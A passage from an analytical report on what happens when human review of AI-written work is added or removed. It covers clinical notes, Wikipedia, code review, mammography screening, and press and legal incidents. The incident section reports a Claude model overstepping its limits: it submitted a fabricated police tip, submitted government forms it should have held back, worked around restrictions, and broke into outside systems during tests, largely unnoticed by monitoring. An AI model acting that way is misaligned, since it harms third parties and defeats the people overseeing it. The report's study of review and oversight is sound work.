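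The design of the approval form may matter too. In many approval tools, approving takes one click but rejecting requires a written reason, which discourages corrections much as the typing requirement did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. A form could reverse this by requiring the reviewer to copy the deadline from the source before approving. Reviewers would probably resent doing this for every sentence, so it suits the one or two details in a letter that would do the most damage if wrong.

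## What happened where a human check was added or removed?

In the best-documented case, a human check against the source removed about nine in ten serious errors, and the sign-off that followed removed about half of the rest. By contrast, a software company let human review of its code decline and saw no rise in the share of changes it had to undo. None of the research described here measured the harm from removing human review of AI-written letters or summaries, so how far each result applies to them is a matter of judgement.

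### Two checks on the same notes

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 medical notes through two human checks. Physicians at two American health organisations dictated the notes in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. To count the errors in each version, the researchers compared it with their own transcript, which they made by replaying the recording at different speeds and consulting the patient's record when a word was hard to hear. Two physicians judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

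| | Software's text | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a significant error | 138 | 32 | 17 |

The transcriptionists cut clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians cut the remaining 41 by 49%. The reductions for all errors were 94% and 29%, respectively.

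The transcriptionists worked from the recording, so their review was a source check. They left a blank for the physician to fill in wherever they couldn't make out the audio. The physicians' review was much closer to a sign-off. They received the edited text, and Zhou and colleagues don't mention them going back to the recording. They could rely on their memory of the patient, but half the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature and one waited 146 days.

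Some of the physicians very likely signed notes without reading them. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained blanks left by the transcriptionists, each marked by a row of question marks and underscores. In three instances, the missing word was clinically significant.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the physicians, because they came second and had to find errors that a trained transcriptionist had missed. One physician dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, to be taken every four hours *as needed* for pain. The software dropped "as needed", which left a sentence that looked correct, and neither reviewer put the words back. The figures are net changes, since a reviewer can add errors while removing others, and the transcriptionists made some of the typing mistakes themselves. The researchers missed some errors too. When two of them marked the same 33 notes, each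 missed about 22% of the errors the other found, mostly in minor words.

Removing the signature from this workflow would have left 41 significant errors instead of 21, or about nine more per hundred notes. The effect of removing the transcriptionist is harder to estimate, because physicians might have read the software's raw text more carefully. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which 23% of breast-imaging reports produced with speech recognition contained major errors, compared with 4% of those dictated conventionally. Those percentages are not adjusted for other differences between the two groups.

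In *For the record*, a discussion of AI scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) cite the study's overall fall in notes with a significant error, from 63.6% to 7.8%, as evidence that human review of drafts makes a meaningful difference. But transcriptionists accounted for most of that fall, from 63.6% to 14.7%, and in the AI workflow the paper describes, only the clinician reviews the draft. The physicians' 49% is therefore the better guide to what a clinician's sign-off adds.

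Even that figure may be too high for today's drafts. Speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial", but a language model's mistakes usually read well. O'Kane and colleagues report an estimate that AI scribes invent something in 1.47% of the sentences they write and omit something from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript. However, a clinician who checks a draft straight after the appointment remembers more than one who signs it the next day.

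### Holding edits for approval

Sign-off should work better when the errors are crude, as they often are on Wikipedia. Several language editions have used a system called FlaggedRevs, which holds edits by new users and people without accounts until a trusted volunteer approves them. Tran and colleagues compared the 12 months before and after 17 editions turned it on. Each edition had its own trend over time, and the model estimated how activity departed from that trend:

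*Y* = edition's trend + β₁ × *on* + β₂ × *on* × *month* + ε

Here *on* is 0 before the system started and 1 afterwards, β₁ is the immediate jump, and β₂ is any later change in slope. The researchers measured *Y* in standard deviations of each edition's monthly figures, so that large editions such as the German one would not outweigh the small ones. They counted an edit as poor if somebody eventually reversed it. The table gives the immediate jumps.

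| Who made the edits | Poor edits the public saw | All poor edits | Share of edits that were poor | Number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without accounts | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.63 |
| First-time account holders | −1.76 | 0.02 | 0.10 | about 0 |
| Returning account holders | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

The large falls in the first column are far greater than chance would produce, except for returning account holders, most of whose edits the system did not hold. Part of the effect is automatic, because a held edit is invisible until someone approves it. But the count would still include a poor edit that a volunteer approved and someone later reversed, so the fall also shows that volunteers stopped many edits that would not have lasted. A poor edit that nobody noticed would count as a good one both before and after the change.

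The other columns show little clear change. People without accounts made fewer edits. Tran and colleagues report that this result was not significant after their correction for multiple tests, although its p-value of 0.003 is below their threshold of 0.00625. New users were very slightly less likely to return. The wiki-level analysis could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so moderate effects on quality or participation remain possible.

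Before the approval system, volunteers already reversed roughly as many poor edits, but only after readers could see them. Approval mainly meant that the edits were corrected sooner. If an organisation removes such a check from a web page, the main effect might be that errors stay visible for longer, provided that people keep looking for them after publication. This doesn't apply to a letter, which can't be changed once it has been sent.

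The study found no sign that contributors took less care, or more, when they knew someone else would check their work. The quality of their edits was about the same before and after approval was introduced. Volunteers editing an encyclopaedia may behave differently from staff who check AI drafts all day.

Approval took far longer in some editions than in others. The German Wikipedia had nearly 20,000 users who could review edits, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. The Russian edition had about 2,400 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. Review protected readers of the Russian edition from vandalism, but they might wait two weeks for a wrong date to be corrected. In April 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, stopped allowing new editions to adopt the system, citing technical problems and the staffing it required.

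### From preprint to journal article

Journals also hold work back until reviewers approve it. Many scientists first post their manuscripts online as preprints, so researchers can compare a paper before and after review.

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with the versions that journals published by April 2020. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Only one paper contradicted its preprint. More than half had smaller changes that softened, strengthened or slightly altered a conclusion.

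Studies of clinical research found even fewer changes. Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*, examined 547 pairs of preprints and journal articles. The main numerical results were identical in 81.1% of pairs and the interpretation was the same in 96.2%, so most changes to the numbers did not change the interpretation. Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, compared reports of 109 trials of COVID-19 drugs. The estimated effect of a drug changed slightly in nine trials and switched direction in one, but no trial's overall conclusion changed.

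The highest estimate comes from *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, which found that conclusions changed in the abstracts of 24% of 139 studies. That figure includes changes between versions of the same preprint, which authors can make without a journal's involvement. Brierley and colleagues warn that their results don't measure the effect of peer review either. Authors may have responded to colleagues' comments or had second thoughts, and some had already been through review at another journal before they posted their preprints.

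These comparisons can therefore give reviewers credit for other people's corrections. They also leave out the papers that reviewers stopped. Of the 1,399 preprints that Janda and colleagues began with, 23% had not appeared in a journal two years later. Nobody knows how many of those failed peer review and how many their authors abandoned or never submitted. A comparison of AI drafts with the letters eventually sent would have the same gap, since reviewers may have thrown away the worst drafts.

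A conclusion that survives review may still be wrong. Reviewers in the planted-error trials found only about a third of the major faults in a paper, so some preprints presumably kept their conclusions because nobody noticed the faults. Much of the revision also concerns parts of the paper other than its conclusions. *An evaluation of the preprints* found that 73% of 60 early preprints about the 2022 mpox outbreak had changed some aspect of their methods by publication.

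The main limitation in applying this evidence to AI drafts is that a preprint has already had a great deal of human attention. Its authors have usually spent months on the work and put their names to it, so peer review is a second check. The low rate of changed conclusions is therefore weak support for releasing a draft that no one has read.

### Code review and later defects

Software projects keep records of both code review and the defects found after release, so in principle these records should show whether review reduces defects. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes several studies that found such a link. Code had fewer defects after release when more people took part in the review, when the reviewers had more experience, and when they knew the project well. In one of the studies, Thompson and Wagner measured how much code had been added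 without review, and concluded that review appears to reduce security problems as well as ordinary defects.

A replication weakened this evidence. McIntosh and colleagues, the first to study the question, had found that participation in review influenced the number of defects after release. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reanalysed their data, added data from Google's Chrome browser and could not reproduce the finding. Adding measures of review to a statistical model left its *R*², the share of the variation in defects that the model accounts for, almost unchanged. A module's size, its past defects and the number of people who had worked on it were much better predictors.

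The replication doesn't show that review is useless, and the paper accepts earlier evidence that reviewers find defects effectively. If teams review their riskiest code most closely, heavily reviewed code could have as many defects as the rest even after review had removed many. Counts of reviewers and comments are also poor measures of how carefully anyone read the code. But the result means an organisation can't assume its defects will rise in proportion to the share of work it stops reviewing.

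### AI-written code with less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to removing a human check. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

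The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues treat as the sign of a substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

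Percentages understate the increase in code that went in without human review. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later about 310. If the shares apply to those totals, the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on also rose, from 39 to about 65, but the total grew faster. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

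There was little or no visible damage. The share of pull requests that were "reverts", meaning they undid an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim that quality held up, because neither measure captures defects that go unfixed, service failures or code that becomes hard to maintain.

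The flat revert rate has other problems as a measure of what is lost when human review is dropped. AI review expanded as human review shrank, so the company had replaced part of the check. The coding models also improved over the same months, which could have lowered the draft error rate and hidden a fall in the catch rate. Finally, the company had unusually good conditions, with many new codebases and no limit on spending on AI tools.

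*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents in open-source projects and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Hypothetically, if 10% of the human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. The same agent made 69.6% of the fixes, so part of the difference may be that projects using agents find it easy to fix small things. The study compares agents with people and doesn't isolate the effect of review. But it suggests that reviewers had few warning signs, because the pull requests that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when they were merged. The clearest sign was the number of commits (separately saved steps) in the change.

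Many faults never lead to a revert. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined agents' bug fixes that projects had merged and found that faster merging and higher acceptance did not reliably mean better code. The agents often left duplicated text and needlessly complicated functions. Such code runs, so nobody has a reason to revert it, but the next person to change it will take longer. Bugs were less common but disproportionately severe.

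Whether code gets human review now depends heavily on who submits it. In open-source projects for AI research, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that a person other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it seems to come from a limited number of prolific contributors. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and later fell below 30%. The paper measures how often people reviewed code, but not what the missing reviews would have caught.

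### Replacing one of two readers

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening removed a human check for some examinations and measured what was missed. In ordinary screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary screening or to screening in which AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

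Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection and workload figures in the table come from an earlier analysis, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
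| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | – | 44% lower |

If every woman would otherwise have had two readings, a 44% reduction in readings means about 88% of the women in the AI group had only one. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, so the screening found the extra cancers without recalling many more healthy women.

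Interval cancers are the closest equivalent in screening to errors that escape review. They are cancers diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's final screening. Some will have grown only after the screening, so no reader could have caught them. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if its interval-cancer rate was at most 20% higher than the rate with two radiologists. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it narrowly met that standard.

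The trial recorded 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It established that the rate was unlikely to be much worse with AI, but it doesn't support Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases".

The rise in sensitivity also needs some care. Sensitivity here is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

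and it can rise because screening misses fewer cancers or because it finds more. In this trial it rose mostly for the second reason. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the additional cancers may have been ones that would have surfaced years later, and others might never have caused any harm. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer.

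Several features of the trial are worth copying when removing a check. A person still read every image, and a second person still read those with the highest risk. The researchers set the acceptable loss before they saw the results. They then waited two years for missed cancers to appear, so they did not have to rely on the readers' assessment of their own performance.

It mattered that at least one radiologist still read every woman's mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the version of the software used in MASAI to past Norwegian mammograms. The software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under the Swedish rule, a single radiologist would have read the other 12.9%. If the low-scoring images had been released without review, nobody would have read them. MASAI is therefore evidence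 about going from two readers to one, but most AI-drafting workflows start with only one.

A mammogram also differs from a draft because the AI didn't produce it. An AI that checks a letter written by a similar model may miss the same kinds of errors that model makes. Still, an organisation that sends every letter to both a reviewer and an approver could run a similar trial. It would randomly assign letters to the full process or to a reduced one in which only the riskiest went to both people. An auditor who didn't know which process each letter had gone through would then check the letters from both groups.

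A trial would need many letters to measure a rare error. MASAI had about 106,000 participants and recorded 175 interval cancers, and its result still could not rule out an 18% increase in the interval cancer rate. A team sending 800 letters a month would take 11 years to send 106,000. A much smaller trial would be enough if one letter in twenty went out with an error, but if only one in a thousand did, a single team would probably never collect enough cases.

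## What has happened when AI work went out unread?

Published cases from 2025 and 2026 include a false tip about a murder, reports on lobbying groups that don't exist, and a legal brief that cited invented rulings. Nobody read the tip or the reports before release, and the lawyers who filed the brief did not check its citations. News outlets have also published faulty AI text that an editor did read. The damage was mostly limited, but some of the errors went unnoticed for months. Someone who reads each draft before release is often also the first person who could notice a new kind of fault.

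### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip said that the sender recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The model left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), so the police could not have replied.

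ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. Nobody had asked it for a tip. The instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A false statement to the police is arguably destructive, but the instructions left that judgement to the model.

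The police website's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why, so nobody outside the department can tell whether a more complete form with a name and phone number would have got through.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had been unaware of it until then, although it was in the website's tip records. The full delay was 81 days, and the department called the "two-month delay" unacceptable.

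Almost any reviewer, even one doing a quick sign-off, would have stopped this tip, because they would know without checking a source that a language model had not seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. But the model was working through random web pages in many steps, and a person who had to confirm every click would soon do so out of habit. It would have taken much less work to hold only the form submissions for approval, since those are the steps that reach other people.

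Instructing a model to wait for approval also may not be enough. In a separate case, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour it disclosed "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A model can work around an instruction to wait for a person in the same way, so software that withholds the ability to submit is a stronger barrier.

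Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. The company still notified each agency involved, briefed the White House and began to change its training. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Evaluators presumably learn less from these tests about how a model behaves on the live web.

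### Reports that no editor saw

Politico, an American political news company, sold subscribers a tool called Report Builder, which wrote reports of about 500 words on request, with headlines and citations to Politico's own articles. No editor reviewed the reports, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The NewsGuild is the union for Politico's journalists, so its account is one side of a dispute, but some of the errors in the reports are easy to verify.

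Tani (2025), in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, describes what staff found when they tried the tool. One asked what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. The tool gave a plausible answer, saying that the weavers were worried about data privacy and the plumbers supported a tax break on tips. Another of the tool's reports referred to the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, although the Supreme Court had overturned the abortion ruling in 2022 and Politico itself had broken that story.

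The question about basket weavers was meant to trick the tool, and few paying subscribers would ask it. The abortion error is more serious because an ordinary question about Indiana politics could produce it. Politico's product team corrected that error after the newsroom pointed it out. The company said the tool was still in beta testing and subscribers were thrilled with the early results.

A second Politico feature, Live Summaries, posted AI text on the home page during the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024. The union said nobody had edited the summaries and they contained factual errors. One used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars, according to Talking Biz News. But MediaPost describes a summary tool that was under editorial control and updated so quickly that editors could barely keep up. This appears to be the same feature.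 If so, Politico did have editors checking the summaries but gave them too little time.

An arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had broken its union contract, which required notice, bargaining and human oversight. The arbitrator called material from Report Builder "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. The finding that Politico had broken the contract did not depend on how many reports were wrong. Politico later agreed to close Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, as The NewsGuild's *VICTORY* reports.

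The Tow Center, a research group at Columbia University, examined Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, for Columbia Journalism Review. It looked at the AI-generated timelines beside the bets. Almost a third of the markets with these AI notes had links that cited the Associated Press but did not lead to real AP articles. One timeline included an invented campaign announcement. The share of individual notes with a bad link could be much lower, since a market can have many notes and needs only one bad link to be counted. If anyone at Polymarket read these timelines before they appeared, they must not have checked those links.

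### Readers who did not check

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that, as far as a reasonable inquiry can establish, the law supports its arguments. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California, lawyers at two firms signed a brief without making that inquiry. According to a May 2025 order by Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court to settle disputes about evidence, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to lawyers at the other, who worked it into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

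Wilner found the argument persuasive and wanted to read the cases it cited, which led to the discovery that some were invented. After Wilner asked about two of the citations, the lawyers filed a corrected brief that still contained other AI errors. Wilner rejected their request for documents and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. The firms had two sets of qualified readers, and each could assume the other had done the checking, as two nurses may in a double check.

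Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one reporter's name appeared on at least 52 articles on the business news site Quartz on 8 October 2026. Most of the site's AI-assisted articles are rewritten from other sources, and Waugh estimates the reporter's output at about 20,000 words a day. Although an adult could read that many words in under an hour and a half, 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves only about nine minutes each to find the source, produce the draft and compare the two. At that pace, a name on an article is weak evidence that somebody checked it against its source, though the pace doesn't prove that the articles contain errors.

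### Readers who missed the fault

Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a list of AI mishaps in the press for Press Gazette, a British trade publication. Several happened at outlets that have editors. The New York Times published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him. Fjell-Ljom found the same fault in AI summaries of meeting minutes. Finding it requires checking the text against a recording or transcript.

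The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-written column by an author who did not exist. The outlet said it had not suspected the writer until it received an invoice that did not match the author's name. Wired had caught a supposed freelance journalist, Margaux Blanchard, in the same way in 2025. In both cases, routine paperwork exposed what editors had missed. Editors usually read a column for its argument and facts, and both can be sound even when the author is fictitious.

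Some breaches of policy can't be found by reading the text. The Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in the editing process, which its policy forbids. The articles may have been accurate and well written, but the breach was in how the writer had worked, and an editor could have learned of it only by asking.

Human readers missed all of these errors, so none of them belongs in an estimate of what is lost by removing human review. Tobitt also notes that commissioning editors sometimes catch fake journalists before publication. An outlet that removed review would lose those catches, which attract much less attention than the failures.

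### How long the errors stood

The table compares the cases in which the discovery is reasonably well documented.

| Work | Who found the fault | When | What correction took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip | Anthropic | After 72 days | Notice to the police, changes to training, loss of live web access in internal evaluations |
| Politico's Report Builder | Journalists at Politico | Within months of launch | Fixes to single errors, then arbitration and closure |
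| Politico's Live Summaries | Journalists at Politico | Around the time of the events | Arbitration and closure |
| Brief in *Lacey* | The special master | Before ruling on the request | About $31,000, and the request failed |
| Mississippi Free Press column | The outlet | When the invoice arrived | A public admission |

In one statement, the union says that Politico did not correct the errors in Live Summaries. In another, it alleges that the company removed them quietly. Both can be true if Politico deleted the text without a correction notice, in which case people who had read the wrong version had no way of learning that it was wrong.

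Removing the reader delays discovery because it changes who sees a fault first. A reviewer works for the organisation and has an easy way to report a problem. A customer may not recognise the fault or may not bother to complain. If each person who sees a faulty draft has a probability *r* of noticing and reporting the fault, and these chances are independent, then the average number of faulty drafts up to and including the first one reported is

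1 / *r*

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an AI system gives the wrong appeal deadline in one letter in 100, and a department sends 800 letters a month. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors needs to see an average of 1.7 faulty letters to catch the first, which takes about six days, and can stop that letter from going out. If nobody reviews the letters and one recipient in 50 reports the error, the department learns of it after an average of 50 faulty letters have gone out, which takes a little over six months. This comparison assumes that the reviewer can recognise the error. A reviewer who believes the wrong deadline is correct will never report it.

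In Philadelphia, the spam filter lowered *r* almost to zero on the receiving side. It kept the false tip from detectives, but also from anyone who might have asked where it came from. That left Anthropic's own later checking as practically the only way to discover the error.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it can be to find such things afterwards. During security tests, Claude models had broken into real computer systems belonging to outside organisations because a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three such incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates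 AI models, and found a fourth incident in them that had happened about seven months earlier, in January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. People could not have read all 481 million, which would take about eight million hours at one minute each. Approval in advance might not have prevented the break-ins. Hacking was the assigned task and the systems were supposed to be simulated, so a reviewer would have had little reason to object.

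### What the cases leave out

Published cases show how unread AI work can go wrong and how people discover the problems, but not how often they occur. Nobody has published a count of how many AI-written letters, summaries and reports sent out unread were fine, and it is quite possible that nearly all were.

Even where incidents have been counted, the rate depends heavily on the total they are divided by. Three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in about 120 million. The second count includes the same three break-ins, but its rate is about 2,500 times lower because Anthropic deliberately included many kinds of transcript that had little to do with hacking. An organisation could make its unread releases look equally safe by counting every internal message its AI system produced. The useful denominator is the number of outputs that reached somebody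 outside and could have done harm.

Some errors are also more likely to come to light than others. Politico's journalists were in a dispute with their employer and had a motive to test the tool with trick questions. Wilner had to rule on the brief, and the fake columnist wanted to be paid. Few people have as strong a reason to look into an error in a letter to one customer, so the published cases probably overrepresent newspapers and courts and underrepresent housing offices and insurers.

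Chance also plays a part in whether the public learns of a case. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes an experiment in which the Daily Beast, an American news site, used AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the site's guardrails. A magazine that covers the news industry had commissioned the article but never ran it, and the public can read about the experiment because Arana posted the article independently.

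These gaps bias the record in opposite directions. Journalists write about failures and ignore uneventful releases, which makes unread work look worse than it is, while errors that nobody notices never become cases, which makes it look better. Counting the published cases in each group therefore can't show whether reviewed work is safer than unreviewed work, which would take an audit of both.

### Who answers for the work

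Roush (2025) reports in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* that when Politico's case reached arbitration, management argued that its experimental AI tools did not have to meet the newsroom's normal editorial standards. Management saw the Report Builder tool as outside the newsroom, and Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, said of its output, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article."

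The arbitrator found that the contract's requirement for human oversight applied to Report Builder, although Politico had compared the tool to a search engine. The comparison has some merit, since a search engine also returns results that no editor has approved. But a search engine points to articles that somebody wrote and edited, whereas Report Builder wrote new sentences and cited Politico's journalists as the source of claims they had never made or seen.

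A company can't expect to escape legal responsibility by leaving a reply unread, either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that the airline allowed claims for a bereavement discount after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The claim was small, and courts elsewhere need not follow the decision, but it is hard to see why choosing not to read a letter should make a company less responsible for it.

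The company loses a specific person who can explain the decision. If a clerk approves a wrong refund letter, a manager can ask what the clerk looked at and why the letter seemed right. If software sends the letter, the manager has to reconstruct the reason from logs, and the customer may find that nobody at the company knows anything about it. How much a reviewer helps depends on whether they actually made a decision. The lawyers in *Lacey* were easy to identify and penalise, but they could not explain citations they had never looked up.

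In the European Union, dropping review can also create a duty to label the text. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, an organisation that publishes text to inform the public "on matters of public interest" must disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. The organisation is exempt if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt. Under the Act's timetable, the duty applied from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

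Both conditions have to be met, so a newspaper that accepts full responsibility for its AI summaries but publishes them without review or editorial control has to label them. If an editor reviews each summary first, the newspaper can leave the label off. The rule would not normally cover the department's letter to one parent about school admissions, because the letter is not published.

The article sets no minimum standard for the review. An editor who approves a summary in five seconds might satisfy it, and "editorial control" could perhaps cover supervision by someone who doesn't read every text. A publisher therefore has some incentive to keep a nominal reviewer even if that person catches very little. Readers would then get unlabelled text that has barely been checked, which is arguably worse than clearly labelled text that nobody has reviewed.

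### Edits as feedback

A reviewer's changes can also improve later drafts, provided that the system learns from them. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues tested this in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). Their system writes a draft, a user edits it, and the system measures the cost as the amount of text the user had to insert, delete or replace. Over *T* drafts, the aim is to keep the total as low as possible:

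*C* = Σ Δ(*y<sub>t</sub>*, *y′<sub>t</sub>*), for *t* = 1 to *T*

Here *y<sub>t</sub>* is the draft, *y′<sub>t</sub>* is the user's version and Δ is the size of the difference between them. After an edit, a language model describes the preference that would explain it, such as a wish for short sentences or bullet points, and the system stores this description with the document. When it next handles a similar document, the system uses the descriptions from the closest earlier cases to write the new draft.

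On both tasks in the study, summarising documents and writing emails, the drafts needed less editing than those of a system that did not learn. But the users were simulated by another language model with fixed style preferences. Real reviewers are less consistent; the clinicians, for example, disagreed about the dizziness warning. The study is good evidence that edits contain information about taste. It is much weaker evidence that the system would learn to get an appeal deadline right, since the correct deadline can change from one letter to the next.

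If nobody reads the drafts, *y′<sub>t</sub>* is always the same as *y<sub>t</sub>* and the measured cost is zero. A dashboard that tracks the amount of editing would show perfect drafts from the day review ended. Worse, a system that treats unedited drafts as good would learn from its own errors as if somebody had approved them. An organisation that stops reviewing should therefore record its drafts as unread and keep them out of any data it uses to improve the system.

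Other people can supply some of the missing feedback. Politico's tool described Roe v. Wade as current law in at least one report, and the product team corrected this after journalists read the tool's output without being asked to and found the error. Customers can also report errors they recognise, such as a wrong name or a refund that never arrives, but their complaints do little to reveal omissions. A parent who never hears about a second round of school admissions has no reason to complain that the letter left it out.

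## How much can automated checks and later corrections recover?

AI reviewers now find roughly 60 to 70% of the errors that researchers plant in scientific papers, so software could probably catch many of the errors a human reader would. It is less clear which ones, because few studies have had people and AI check the same drafts and recorded the errors that only the people found. Correcting work after release recovers less. A publisher can fix a web page within minutes of learning about a mistake, but can't take back private information that a stranger has already read.

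How much of a reader's work an automated check can recover depends on how many of the same errors they catch, as well as on how often each catches errors. Suppose 100 drafts contain one error each, and the reader and the check both catch 60. At one extreme, they catch the same 60, and removing the reader lets no more errors through. At the other, the check catches all 40 errors that the reader misses but only 20 of the reader's 60, so removing the reader lets 40 more through. If their catches are independent of each other, 24 more get through.

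### Exact checks

Automated checks are most reliable when an error breaks a rule that someone can state exactly. They can confirm that a refund matches the order record or that a refusal letter contains every item on a checklist, and they check every letter equally thoroughly, however many there are.

Mathematicians have an especially powerful check of this kind in proof assistants such as Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof, however persuasive it sounds. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe a proof about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI's agents produced in 88 hours. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Mathematicians still had to make sure that the statement Lean had checked was the one OpenAI had announced. Similarly, software can confirm that the deadline in a letter matches the rulebook even when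 the parent had asked about a different rule.

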